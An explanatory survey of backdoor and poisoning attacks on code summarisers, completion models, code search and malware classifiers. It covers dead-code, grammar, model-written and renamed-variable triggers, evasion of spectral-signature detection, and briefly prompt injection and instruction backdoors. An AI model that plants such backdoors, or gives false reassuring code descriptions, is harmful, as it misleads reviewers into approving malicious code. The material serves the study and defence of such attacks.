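# Backdoor and poisoning attacks on machine-learning models of code and malware

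## Code models, malware classifiers and what a backdoor in them is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its users expect. Attackers can plant backdoors because a model learns its behaviour from examples, and developers gather too many of them to check by hand, often from sources that anyone can contribute to. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image-recognition models. In 2020 they turned to models that read or write program code and models that decide whether a file is malware.

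### Three kinds of model

A code summariser takes a function and returns a sentence that describes it. For a short Java function that returns text backwards, the sentence should be something like "Reverses the given string" (an example from *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Some summarisers return only a suitable name for the function. Companies use these models to write documentation and describe pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague must approve before they enter a shared codebase. A reviewer who relies on a false description may approve harmful code.

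A completion model takes the code a programmer has typed so far and returns a ranked list of likely continuations. If the programmer is writing a call to a standard encryption routine and must name an encryption mode, the model might rank CBC first and ECB lower down. ECB is a bad choice because it encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption and an eavesdropper can see the repetition. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) built one of the earliest attacks on completion models around this choice of mode.

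A malware classifier takes a list of a file's measurements, called features, as input and returns 0 for benign or 1 for malicious. The features might include the file's size, the number of sections it contains and counts of the text strings inside it. In EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, each file becomes a list of 2,351 numbers. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers of this type in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. These classifiers judge a file without running it and are often the first line of defence on a user's machine.

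Developers now build most code models in two stages, as the review *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes. In pre-training, the model learns from a large general body of code through a task that needs no human labels, such as guessing hidden words. Fine-tuning then trains it for one job on a smaller dataset, such as functions paired with their descriptions. One pre-trained model can serve many tasks, which saves a great deal of work. But the two stages also give an attacker more places to interfere, because they can tamper with the data for either stage or with the file of weights (the numbers set by training) that passes between them. Severi and colleagues trained the EMBER classifiers more simply, directly on labelled files.

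### The formal definition

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, gave the definition that most later work on code has kept. Let F be the trained model, x an input and y the correct output for it. A backdoor is a pair of operations. The trigger operation t turns x into a slightly different input t(x). The target operation r turns the correct output y into r(y), the output that the attacker wants. The backdoor's success rate is the probability

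P[F(t(x)) = r(y)]

for a pair (x, y) drawn at random from the data on which the model is meant to work.

For a summariser, t might insert a statement that never runs because its condition is always false. Programmers call this dead code. It leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, which matters to the attacker, since a trigger that broke the program would attract attention. The target operation can be static, so that r gives the same output whatever y was: a malware classifier that labels every file with the trigger as safe has a static target. A dynamic target depends on the correct answer. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's illustration is a summariser that puts a claim of thread safety in front of an otherwise accurate description. (Thread-safe code can run several times at once without errors.)

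To install the backdoor by poisoning, the attacker adds pairs of the form (t(x), r(y)) to the training data, and the model learns the association along with everything else. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* that the trigger may be a pattern the input already contains, in which case t leaves the input unchanged and the attacker changes only the outputs. The attack on encryption modes uses this kind of trigger, which the programmer supplies by reaching the point in the code where a mode is needed.

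An attacker needs more than a high success rate. Severi and colleagues define the other requirements by comparing a backdoored model F_b with a model F trained on clean data. The two should agree on ordinary inputs X, so F_b(X) = F(X). On triggered inputs X_b, whose correct label is y, the clean model should still be right, F(X_b) = y, while the backdoored model gives the attacker's answer, F_b(X_b) ≠ y.

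Accuracy tests miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. A developer estimates P[F(x) = y] on examples held back from training. None of these examples has passed through t, so the test doesn't measure F(t(x)). In one of Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's experiments, a clean model that named Java functions had an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 36.4. After they poisoned 1% of the training data, the score was 37.3 and the backdoor worked on 99.9% of triggered inputs. Their models are small and old by current standards, but accuracy also changed little in a more recent study. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of operations and reports that poisoning up to 0.5% of the data changed a defect detector's average accuracy by at most 0.6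 points. A developer who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor in minutes, but only the attacker knows it.

### What a backdoor is not

Evasion is the attack most similar to a backdoor. An evasion attacker leaves the model unchanged and exploits a weakness it already has, altering an input until the model gets it wrong. For example, the attacker might pad a malicious file until a classifier labels it benign. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness in advance, which takes more effort at first, but can then reuse one trigger on many inputs.

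A backdoor's effect can be hard to distinguish from ordinary misclassification in measured results. Lee and colleagues inserted triggers into defective functions and ran an unpoisoned defect detector on them. Depending on the trigger, it labelled between 51% and 63% of them as free of defects, which was the attacker's target. They attributed this to ordinary misclassification, which is consistent with the detector's accuracy of only about 63% on clean code. A success rate of 60% on this task could therefore be very weak evidence of a backdoor. With one dead-code trigger and 0.1% of the training data poisoned at random, the attack succeeded on 60.6% of inputs, only 3.9 points above the clean model's rate. Success rates should be compared with those of a clean model, at least where the model might give the target answer anyway. In code repair, the target was one exact piece of faulty code,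 which an unpoisoned model had essentially no chance of producing.

Prompt injection is a separate threat to language models that take instructions in text, and it does not involve training. The attacker places instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or a comment in a file, and the model follows them as though its user had written them.

The "instruction backdoor", the subject of *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026), is hard to classify. The attacker writes a rule linking a trigger to a target into the standing instructions of a customised coding assistant, or into the worked examples that accompany them. One technique that the study adapts to code, BadChain, adds a false reasoning step to some of the worked examples and marks those examples with a trigger phrase. As with other backdoors, a person using the assistant sees normal behaviour until the trigger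 appears. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*, accordingly count prompt poisoning as a poisoning attack. However, the attack leaves the weights untouched, and the behaviour vanishes as soon as someone replaces the instructions. Its mechanism is therefore closer to prompt injection. Classifying it that way is also more useful to a defender, who needs to read the instructions and would learn nothing from inspecting the training data.

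The third source of confusion is that completion models suggest insecure code even without an attacker, because they train on code by real programmers, who often make insecure choices. Schuster and colleagues chose their payloads, which they call "baits", from mistakes that programmers were already making. These included the use of ECB and of SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections that some parts of Python's standard library used by default until 2016.

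Imagine a programmer whose completion model suggests ECB. Nothing in that suggestion reveals whether the model picked up a bad habit or an attacker put it there. The difference shows only in comparison. In nearly all of Schuster and colleagues' tests of model poisoning, the models gave the insecure option a probability of 0–20% before the attack and 30–100% after it. Those ranges come close to touching, and an investigator without a clean copy of the model might reasonably hesitate over a figure of 25%. What makes it a backdoor is that somebody chose the trigger and the target and planted the link between them. (Models can also contain trigger-like patterns that nobody planted, a complication for anyone who tests a finished model.)

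### Measuring a backdoor

Wang and colleagues compute the two main measures with one formula, the fraction of inputs in a set for which the model gives the target. If every input contains the trigger, this fraction is the attack success rate, which estimates the probability in the formal definition. If the inputs are clean, it is the false trigger rate. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a false trigger rate close to zero, because a strange output on ordinary code might lead a user to investigate.

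Suppose an attacker wants a summariser to return one fixed, reassuring sentence whenever a function contains a certain line of dead code. Suppose also that the developer trains the summariser on 200,000 functions, 100 of which come from the attacker.

| Measure | What it counts | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | Training samples that the attacker controls | 100 of 200,000, or 0.05% |
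| Attack success rate | Triggered functions that receive the target sentence | 870 of 1,000, or 87% |
| False trigger rate | Clean functions that receive the target sentence | 4 of 10,000, or 0.04% |
| Clean performance | BLEU-4, the overlap in wording with human descriptions | 19.1, against 19.2 for a clean model |

The developer sees the last row and, in principle, the third. A drop of 0.1 in BLEU-4 is too small to raise suspicion, and four odd sentences in ten thousand are easy to attribute to the usual errors of such models. Only someone who has the trigger can see the 87%.

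Papers on malware often report the opposite of the attack success rate. Severi and colleagues give the backdoored classifier's accuracy on malware that carries the trigger, so a low number means a strong attack. In their test on EMBER, the attacker controlled 6,000 of 600,000 training files, a poisoning rate of 1%, and used a trigger of eight features. The best version of the attack reduced average accuracy on triggered malware to below 3%. The classifier therefore passed more than 97% of those files as benign, an attack success rate above 97%. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1% on average. Severi and colleagues counted only malware that the clean classifier had recognised correctly, so its ordinary misses do not inflate the result as they could for the defect detector.

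The false trigger rate is less useful for malware classifiers. The target label there is "benign", which is the correct answer for every harmless file, so counting the clean inputs that receive it would mostly count correct classifications. Severi and colleagues instead track false positives, meaning harmless files that the classifier flags as malicious. Their attack barely changed this figure, which security companies watch closely because false alarms cost them money.

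### What the attacker can touch

Data poisoning is one of two routes to a backdoored model. The attacker can change only the training samples. Schuster and colleagues noted that many people can do this, because code-completion models train on thousands of public repositories and the owner of each can add or edit files at will. Model developers tend to choose popular repositories, but an attacker can buy popularity. In 2020, about 600 stars, which users give to projects they like on the code-hosting site GitHub, put a project among the top 5,000 in Python, and several services offered to sell them. The attacker still can't control how the developer trains the model, may not know its design, and can't be sure the developer will collect the poisoned files. Yang and colleagues treat a poisoning rate of 5% as the ceiling for a realistic attack, but even that is high for a dataset of half a million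 functions, where the attacker would have to poison 25,000 of them.

In model poisoning, the attacker trains the model or edits its weights directly before others use it. This requires access to the supply chain, such as control of the training server or of the editor plug-in that contains the model. The poisoning rate then no longer limits the attacker, who can train on as many crafted samples as needed. The change is also hard to spot afterwards. Schuster and colleagues observed that software teams rarely keep a record of who changed a model's weights, though they can trace each line of code to the person who wrote it.

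The plausible route depends on who builds the model. Severi and colleagues argue that security companies guard their training process too carefully for model poisoning to be a likely threat to malware classifiers. Data poisoning is still plausible because these companies buy their training files from platforms that accept samples from anyone. Independent antivirus engines label those samples, so the attacker has to use a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned files have correct labels.

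The weights of code models have become a more serious concern because so many developers download models that someone else has trained. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes model poisoning of coding agents, which run commands and edit files on their own. The attacker's target is an action that the agent carries out. Fine-tuning on the attacker's examples at first made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, which a careful user might have noticed. A short phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on rewards for success, then restored most or all of the lost performance without disabling the backdoor.

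## Code summarisers that give a false description when a trigger is present

The earliest backdoors in models of source code targeted the name that a summariser gives to a function. A trigger is harder to add to a program than to an image, because a photograph with a few changed pixels still shows the same scene, while one stray word can stop a program from compiling and one extra statement can change what it does. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, who believed they were the first to study backdoors in such models, therefore chose dead code as the trigger.

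### One function, four backdoors

A fixed trigger is the same piece of dead code in every poisoned sample. In the 2020 experiments, it was an if statement at the start of the function that would print a message if a random number between 0 and 1 fell below zero. A grammar trigger varies from sample to sample because a small set of rules generates it by random choice. It is either an if statement or a while loop, and its condition compares a mathematical function, such as a sine or a square root, with a number that makes the condition false. The code inside would print a message or raise an error.

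Once someone notices a fixed trigger, they can find every other copy with a text search. Triggers generated from a grammar vary in wording, so they are harder to find this way. But the variation should also make the backdoor harder to install, because the model has to learn what the variants have in common.

Either kind of trigger can go with a static or a dynamic target. Take a harmless function that adds one to a website's visitor count. Its true description is "Adds one to the visitor count." An attacker could turn it into four different poisoned samples:

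| Trigger | Target | Dead code in the function | Description in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Static | An if statement that needs a negative random number | "Loads the data safely." |
| Fixed | Dynamic | The same if statement | "This function is thread-safe. Adds one to the visitor count." |
| Grammar | Static | A while loop that needs a square root below −40 | "Loads the data safely." |
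| Grammar | Dynamic | A while loop that needs a sine above 12 | "This function is thread-safe. Adds one to the visitor count." |

The claim of thread safety is false. If two people visit at the same moment, two copies of the function may both read 41 and both write 42, so one visit isn't counted.

Suppose the attacker then poisons a second function, which sorts a list. The fixed trigger stays exactly as it was, while the grammar might produce an if statement that needs a cosine above 7. The static target is still "Loads the data safely", which describes neither function. The dynamic target becomes "This function is thread-safe. Sorts a list." To produce it, a model must describe the function correctly and add the false claim as well. (Hussain and colleagues use the term "dynamic trigger" for any trigger that varies between samples, which has nothing to do with whether the target is dynamic.)

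### The 2020 experiments

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi attacked summarisers that produced names, so their targets were simpler than these sentences and did not include the claim of thread safety. Their static target was "create entry", a name they picked at random. Their dynamic target was the correct name with "new" in front, so "increment visitors" would become "new increment visitors".

They tested two designs, both now long superseded. The first, seq2seq, reads a function as a sequence of up to 128 words and symbols. The second, code2seq, reads the function's syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, by sampling paths between the tree's outer points. The training sets contained about 490,000 Java functions and 408,000 Python functions. To poison them, the researchers picked functions at random and added a second copy of each with the trigger and the target, leaving the original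 in place. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Target | Trigger | Poisoning rate | seq2seq, Java | seq2seq, Python | code2seq, Java | code2seq, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Fixed | 1% | 99.9 | 97.8 | 93.6 | 97.9 |
| Static | Grammar | 1% | 97.2 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| Static | Fixed | 5% | 99.9 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| Static | Grammar | 5% | 99.9 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
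| Dynamic | Fixed | 5% | 29.2 | 18.3 | 26.2 | 8.9 |
| Dynamic | Grammar | 5% | 28.2 | 18.6 | 26.3 | 9.6 |
| Dynamic | Fixed | 10% | 69.8 | 17.7 | 65.8 | 9.7 |
| Dynamic | Grammar | 10% | 67.9 | 17.3 | 59.0 | 10.0 |

With static targets and a poisoning rate of 1% (about 4,900 extra functions in Java), seven of the eight models gave the target name on more than 93% of triggered inputs. The researchers were surprised that grammar triggers worked almost as well as fixed ones. The only clear exception was code2seq on Python at the 1% rate, and that gap nearly disappeared at 5%. Across all 32 models, F1 scores on clean functions fell by at most 1.1 points.

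Attacks with dynamic targets were much harder. Even at a poisoning rate of 10%, the success rate reached only 59–70% in Java and stayed below 19% in Python. That poisoning rate meant adding about 54,000 functions to the Java data.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi attribute the Python result to the difficulty of the task, since Python code follows looser conventions and rarely declares its types. Their scoring may have contributed too. They counted a dynamic attack as successful only if the output was "new" followed by exactly the name that the model gave the same function without the trigger. If the dead code changed any other word in the name, the attack failed even when "new" appeared. This probably happened often, because even the clean Python models predicted names poorly, with F1 scores of only 26.7 and 18.1. The low success rates may therefore understate how well the models had learned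 the trigger. The paper's detection results are consistent with this, as its method found over 99% of the dynamic-target samples in the Python data for seq2seq, where the attack rarely succeeded.

### Could a compiler strip out the trigger?

Compilers routinely delete dead code to make programs smaller and faster. In principle, a developer could run the same kind of analysis on the training data and remove the triggers before training the model.

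Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi replied that compilers only catch simple cases. They gave the example of the condition sin(x) < −2, which is always false because a sine never falls below −1. The widely used compiler Clang could not detect this even at its highest optimisation setting. They also tried JBMC, a tool that tries to prove facts about Java programs mathematically, and it failed on the same condition. They argued that an attacker could keep evading any tool of this kind by making the condition even harder to analyse.

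The reply is convincing about proof, but a defender can discard suspicious code without proving that it is dead. That proof matters when deleting code from a working program, whereas removing one function from a training set of half a million does almost no harm. A developer could therefore discard every function that compares a sine with −2 and accept a few mistakes. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) likewise describes inserted statements as easy for people or static analysis tools (programs that examine code without running it) to detect, and concentrates on triggers made from renamed variables and functions.

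People can find dead-code triggers when they are looking for them. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave three software engineers samples of 375 functions from training sets with a 5% poisoning rate and asked them to find the poisoned ones. The engineers knew what data poisoning was but not what the triggers looked like. They found every fixed trigger, in 44 minutes on average, and 89% of the grammar triggers, in 67 minutes. One engineer noticed the same exception-handling statement for the third time and used his editor's search function to find the rest. That method does not work for grammar triggers, and another engineer said he had to reread the code. Three people is a tiny sample, and nobody could read 300,000 functions this way.

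Some later experiments also used triggers that the 2020 reply doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues' fixed trigger is code that runs only if one is less than zero. An ordinary compiler can resolve a comparison between two constants, so even crude cleaning of the training data could remove this trigger. The study's success rates apply to developers who do no such cleaning.

An attacker can avoid the objection by using a trigger that isn't dead code. The attacker could replace a number with a sum that gives the same result, although compilers routinely simplify such sums too. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) examines another option, swapping a common code pattern for an equivalent one. Everything in the function still runs after the swap, so a pass that deletes dead code has nothing to delete.

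### From names to sentences

Yang and colleagues attacked three pre-trained models, CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5, which had become available by the time of their study. They fine-tuned the models on 300,000 Python functions paired with descriptions. CodeBERT can process code but has no component for generating text, so they added an untrained one. They mainly studied a stealthier trigger made of renamed variables, and used the two dead-code triggers for comparison.

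The static target was now a whole sentence: "This function is to load train data from the disk safely." At a poisoning rate of 5%, both dead-code triggers produced it on 100% of triggered inputs in all three models. The models' earlier training on ordinary code did not stop them learning the false association during fine-tuning. This shows only that an attacker with 15,000 poisoned functions could succeed, and later work studied much smaller numbers of poisoned functions.

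The sentence has become fairly standard. Wang and colleagues used it for Java, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) uses a slightly garbled version for Python. Researchers find it useful because a clean model would almost never write it by chance. It would be less useful to an attacker, because a sentence about loading training data looks obviously wrong on a function that reverses a string, and a reader might then check the code more carefully.

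The attacker can get around this by writing harmful code that actually loads data, so that the sentence fits. But the attacker has to choose the sentence before the model is trained, perhaps many months before using it, and can then disguise only code that fits it. A dynamic target would remove this restriction, since the description would be accurate apart from the false claim. All three studies used static targets, however, so they provide no new evidence on dynamic targets, for which the 2020 results were rather weak.

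### Triggers written by a language model

A dead-code trigger is unrelated to the function around it, so it can look out of place. For example, a square root looks odd in a visitor counter whatever numbers the attacker chooses. In *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this by having a language model write a different trigger for each function.

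In their method, the attacker picks a statement at random and gives the code up to that point to CodeGPT, a language model trained on code. CodeGPT writes a plausible continuation, and the attacker inserts it after the chosen statement. If the result doesn't compile, the attacker generates another. In one example, the inserted lines set up a database helper and use it to create an account, which would look ordinary in many business applications. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker generates a snippet for the new function in the same way.

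No two triggers in these samples are the same, so Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognise the kind of code that CodeGPT writes. When they ran their own detection tool on the poisoned data, it mostly picked out words that CodeGPT used often, which supports this explanation. But if the trigger is a language model's style, the attacker risks having the backdoor set off by accident, because an honest programmer might write code with a similar model. Li and colleagues checked 500 clean functions and found none of their triggers, but a snippet written for one function is unlikely to recur word for word in another. The more relevant test is whether the backdoored model gives the target description on clean code, and Wang and colleagues found that this happened more often with model-written triggers than with the other two kinds.

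Li and colleagues did not test summarisers. They attacked models that detect defects, recognise duplicated code and repair bugs, at a poisoning rate of 2%:

| Task | Model | Ordinary dead code | Model-written trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | TextCNN | 99.84% | 89.38% |
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 99.42% | 98.25% |
| Duplicate detection | LSTM | 99.88% | 93.04% |
| Duplicate detection | CodeBERT | 100% | 97.34% |
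| Code repair | Transformer | 99.96% | 100% |
| Code repair | CodeBERT | 99.92% | 100% |

These attack success rates count only inputs that the poisoned model answered differently without the trigger. Model-written triggers were a little weaker for the two detection tasks, mostly on the older models, and made no difference to code repair.

Model-written triggers looked slightly more natural than dead code. Li and colleagues asked ten computer science students to rate the naturalness of a set of functions, with about 30 seconds for each. On a scale from −1 to 1, clean functions averaged 0.85, those with model-written triggers 0.80 and those with dead code 0.75. The students also counted an average of 1.8 abnormal lines in functions with dead code, 1.6 in those with model-written triggers and 1.4 in clean functions. With so few raters and so little time per function, these differences don't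 support much more than the ranking.

Another drawback of the method is that CodeGPT's lines, unlike dead code, may run and change what the function does. Li and colleagues accepted this because nobody executes the functions in a training set. But when the attacker uses the backdoor, the code that carries the trigger has to work, so the attacker would need to check each snippet first.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem when they adapted the idea to summarisation. They used a newer model, CodeT5+, which uses the code on both sides of the gap it fills. CodeGPT uses only the code before the gap, and they found that its snippets were often irrelevant when the gap fell in the first few lines. They also placed the generated code inside a comment, which doesn't run. Once the poisoning rate passed 0.5%, these triggers succeeded on more than 95% of inputs in each of three pre-trained summarisers.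 Code inside a comment doesn't look especially strange, since programmers often disable old lines this way. However, a developer who strips comments from both the training data and the model's inputs would remove the trigger completely without having to identify it.

### Would a false description deceive a reviewer?

Researchers are concerned about harm during code review. Wang and colleagues give the example of Qodo Merge, a tool that uses language models to describe pull requests. An attacker gets poisoned samples into a summariser's training data, and a software company later adopts that summariser for its reviews. The attacker then submits a pull request containing harmful code and the trigger. The model describes the change as harmless, and the reviewer approves it. At this last stage, the only access the attacker needs to the company's systems is the ability to propose a change, which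 many open-source projects give to anyone.

Wang and colleagues argue that descriptions matter most for flaws in business logic. Suppose a change to an online shop lets a customer redeem a valuable coupon several times. A defect detector may miss the flaw because it has no information about the shop's rules. An accurate description might make the mistake obvious to someone who knows those rules, but a backdoored summariser could leave out the repeated redemption. The team's experiments only replaced the whole description with one fixed sentence. Leaving out a single damaging detail from an otherwise accurate description would need something closer to a dynamic target.

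The scenario depends on reviewers reading the description instead of at least part of the code. Wang and colleagues support this with a statement from Kuku FM, an audio company, that generated descriptions are "very useful to verify if the code meets all the requirements". This single customer's statement suggests that some reviewers use descriptions as a check, but it doesn't show how often they approve a change without also reading the code.

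None of these studies measured whether people would approve a code change based on a generated description. The engineers in the study by Yang and colleagues searched for poisoned training samples, and the students in the study by Li and colleagues rated how natural code looked. The researchers used single functions to test their attacks on summarisers, whereas a pull request may change many functions across several files. They did not attack a working review tool.

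The engineers' success at finding dead code is only partly reassuring, because they knew that some samples were poisoned and repetition helped them spot the fixed trigger. A reviewer has no such warning and may see the trigger only once. But the reviewer also has far less code to read, and an if statement that tests whether a random number is negative is odd enough to raise suspicion on its own. A reviewer who reads every line has a fair chance of noticing either the trigger or the harmful code, while one who reads only the description will see neither. Researchers could measure how much the false description adds to the danger by showing reviewers the same harmful change with a true description, a false one or none, and comparing how many approve it.

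## Finding poisoned samples, and triggers designed to escape the search

A developer who suspects that a training set is poisoned needs software to narrow the search for the planted samples. The detectors described here mostly examine the training data before the developer trains the final model. They look for a way that poisoned samples, as a group, differ from ordinary code, and they don't need to know the trigger in advance. Attackers have responded by making that difference smaller.

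### How spectral signatures work

In 2018, Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry developed one of the most widely used detectors of poisoned samples for image classifiers, and Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted it to code. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before producing an output. A backdoored network can react to a trigger only if the trigger affects these numbers. The representations of poisoned samples therefore tend to share a statistical trace, called a spectral signature, even if the samples' code looks different.

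The search has six steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Record the model's internal representation R(x) of each training sample x.
3. Calculate the mean representation R̂ and subtract it from every R(x).
4. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its leading right singular vector v. This is the direction in which the samples are most spread out.
5. Give each sample the score s(x) = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)², the square of its distance from the mean along v.
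6. Remove the samples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest. The number to remove is 1.5 times the assumed poisoning rate ε, so a developer who assumes 5% removes 7.5% of the data.

The method works if the average poisoned sample is far enough from the average clean one. If δ is the difference between the two averages, poisoning adds ε(1 − ε)|δ|² to the variance along δ. When this added variance is large compared with the ordinary variation between functions, v points roughly along δ and the poisoned samples receive high scores. The added variance shrinks as ε approaches zero, which helps explain why detection tends to fail at very low poisoning rates.

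Real representations contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a developer has ten samples, two of them poisoned, with these invented representations:

| Sample | Representation | After subtracting the mean (3, 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | (7, 8) | (4, 5) | 40.5 |
| Poisoned | (8, 7) | (5, 4) | 40.5 |
| Clean | (0, 0) | (−3, −3) | 18 |
| Clean | (1, 2) | (−2, −1) | 4.5 |
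| Clean | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) | 4.5 |
| Clean | (1, 3) | (−2, 0) | 2 |
| Clean | (3, 1) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| Clean | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Clean | (3, 2) | (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| Clean | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The points spread out most along the diagonal, so v is (1/√2, 1/√2), or about (0.71, 0.71). The first sample lies (4 + 5)/√2 = 6.36 from the mean along v, and the square of that distance is 40.5. The developer assumes a poisoning rate of 20% and removes the top 30%, which is three samples: the two poisoned ones and the clean one at (0, 0), which is unusual for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Removing more samples than the assumed number of poisoned ones gives some protection against errors in the ranking, but it also discards some good data.

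### Adapting the method to code

The tests on images assumed that the defender knew the target. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi could not assume this for summarisers, whose output can be any sequence of words, so they searched the whole training set at once. They also found that one direction was often not enough. The image triggers were single pixels or small shapes, but a piece of dead code changes a function in several ways and may leave traces in several directions. They therefore measured each sample's distance from the mean across the top k singular vectors together, and settled on k = 10.

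The other decision was which internal numbers to use. Counts of the words in a function did not separate poisoned from clean samples at all. The encoder output and the context vectors worked better. The encoder output is the model's summary of the whole function before it starts to write. A context vector is the weighted mixture of parts of the function that the model uses when it writes one word of the output. Each sample has several context vectors and takes the score of the highest-scoring one.

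Neither choice was reliably better. For Java functions with a static target, the search removed these percentages of the poisoned samples:

| Model | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Encoder output | Context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Fixed | 1% | 99.6 | 0 |
| seq2seq | Grammar | 1% | 3.9 | 0 |
| seq2seq | Fixed | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| seq2seq | Grammar | 5% | 99.9 | 100 |
| code2seq | Fixed | 1% | 0 | 64.5 |
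| code2seq | Grammar | 1% | 0 | 34.2 |
| code2seq | Fixed | 5% | 17.6 | 96.9 |
| code2seq | Grammar | 5% | 6.0 | 96.0 |

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi attribute the poor results of code2seq's encoder output to the model calculating it as a plain average over many paths through the syntax tree. The context vectors instead give more weight to the paths that influence the model's output. A developer with a new model might be able to reason this way, but could not compare percentages as the researchers did without knowing which samples are poisoned.

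Removing most of the poisoned samples does not always remove the backdoor. In the last row of the table, the search caught 96% of the approximately 26,000 functions the attacker had added, leaving roughly 1,000. The retrained model still produced the attacker's target output on 31.6% of triggered inputs.

### AFRAIDOOR: different names in every function

Yang and colleagues designed the AFRAIDOOR attack to avoid leaving such a trace. Dead code pushes every poisoned sample in much the same direction, so the samples gather in one place, as the points (7, 8) and (8, 7) do in the example. AFRAIDOOR instead renames the variables in a function, and the new names differ from one function to the next. These small edits do not change what the program does.

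The attacker trains a small separate model on clean code and uses it to find names that push that model's prediction towards the target. Random names would give the developer's model nothing to learn, but these all have some association with the same output. Because the names are also tailored to each function, the poisoned samples stay closer to the clean ones and don't form a separate cluster. To use the backdoor later, the attacker chooses names for the harmful function with the same small model.

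The attacker doesn't need to know which model the developer will train. In the experiments, the small model was a simple, older design that predicted function names, but its triggers worked on three pre-trained models, whether those models named functions or wrote descriptions. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 94–99% of triggered inputs, slightly below the 100% for dead-code triggers.

Detection was far harder. At a poisoning rate of 5%, spectral signatures and human reviewers found these shares of the poisoned samples:

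| Trigger | Spectral signatures, summarisation | Spectral signatures, function names | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFRAIDOOR | 1.42% | 29.81% | 4.45% |
| Fixed dead code | 94.71% | 89.45% | 100% |
| Grammar dead code | 94.97% | 74.51% | 88.89% |

(The paper also gives 89.34% for fixed triggers on function names, which is the correct average of its detailed results.) The spectral figures are averages over searches with one, two and three singular vectors, and each search removed exactly 5% of the data. Removing 5% at random would catch about 5% of the poisoned samples, so the search for AFRAIDOOR in the summarisation data did worse than chance. Removing 7.5% raised detection there to only 6.87%. On function names the search did much better than chance but still missed most of the samples.

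After filtering, AFRAIDOOR still succeeded on 93% of triggered inputs for summarisation and 77% for function names. Success rates for fixed and grammar triggers fell to 10% and 12%. Yang and colleagues applied the filter to the inputs as well as the training data, and counted any input it caught as a failed attack. The low rates for dead code therefore don't prove that the retrained models were free of the backdoor.

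The only human reviewers were the three engineers who had found most of the dead code. Judging by their percentages, each set of functions contained about 15 poisoned ones. Two of the engineers each found one AFRAIDOOR sample, and the third found none. They spent an average of 126 minutes on the task, and about 97% of the functions they flagged were clean. One said he had ended up marking whatever code looked messy.

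Yang and colleagues report that the difference in finishing times is statistically significant at p < 0.01, but the test they used can't produce a value that low with only three people, even if the three AFRAIDOOR times are compared with all six of the others. The difference in detection is still large enough to be convincing for these engineers and these samples.

Yang and colleagues also tried activation clustering, an older detector that sorts the model's internal representations of the samples into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned. If it worked, the smaller group's share of the samples would roughly match the poisoning rate. That rate never exceeded 5% in their tests, but the smaller group held between 6% and 48% of the samples. With the fixed trigger in the summarisation data poisoned at 5%, the smaller group held 46% of the samples and none of the poisoned ones. The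 method always produces two groups, and here they evidently reflected some other difference between functions.

### BADCODE: a changed ranking in code search

Names can also serve as triggers in code search, where a programmer describes a task in plain English and a model ranks existing code by how well it fits. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents one such attack, BADCODE. The attacker picks a word that is common in searches, such as "file", and adds a short suffix to one function or variable name in vulnerable code. When a search contains the chosen word, the backdoored model ranks that code higher.

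Suffixes worked well when they were name fragments that already tended to appear in code about the same subject as the chosen word, while random suffixes barely changed the ranking. In one example, a function for checking web addresses rose from thirteenth place to first, despite a known flaw that could let an attacker take a website offline.

Sun and colleagues mostly tested snippets that started halfway down the search results. After the suffix was added to the snippets, an unpoisoned model ranked them 47% of the way down on average, and BADCODE raised them to 11%. An earlier attack by Wan and colleagues in 2022, which used dead code, reached only 28%. In a long list, most programmers would still not see a result 11% of the way down, and only 1.6% of the snippets entered the top five. A more realistic test started with the snippet in eleventh place, just below the results that a search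 engine typically shows. BADCODE lifted it into the top ten in 79% of searches, compared with 65% for dead code. The poisoning rate was high, at roughly 5–12% depending on the word.

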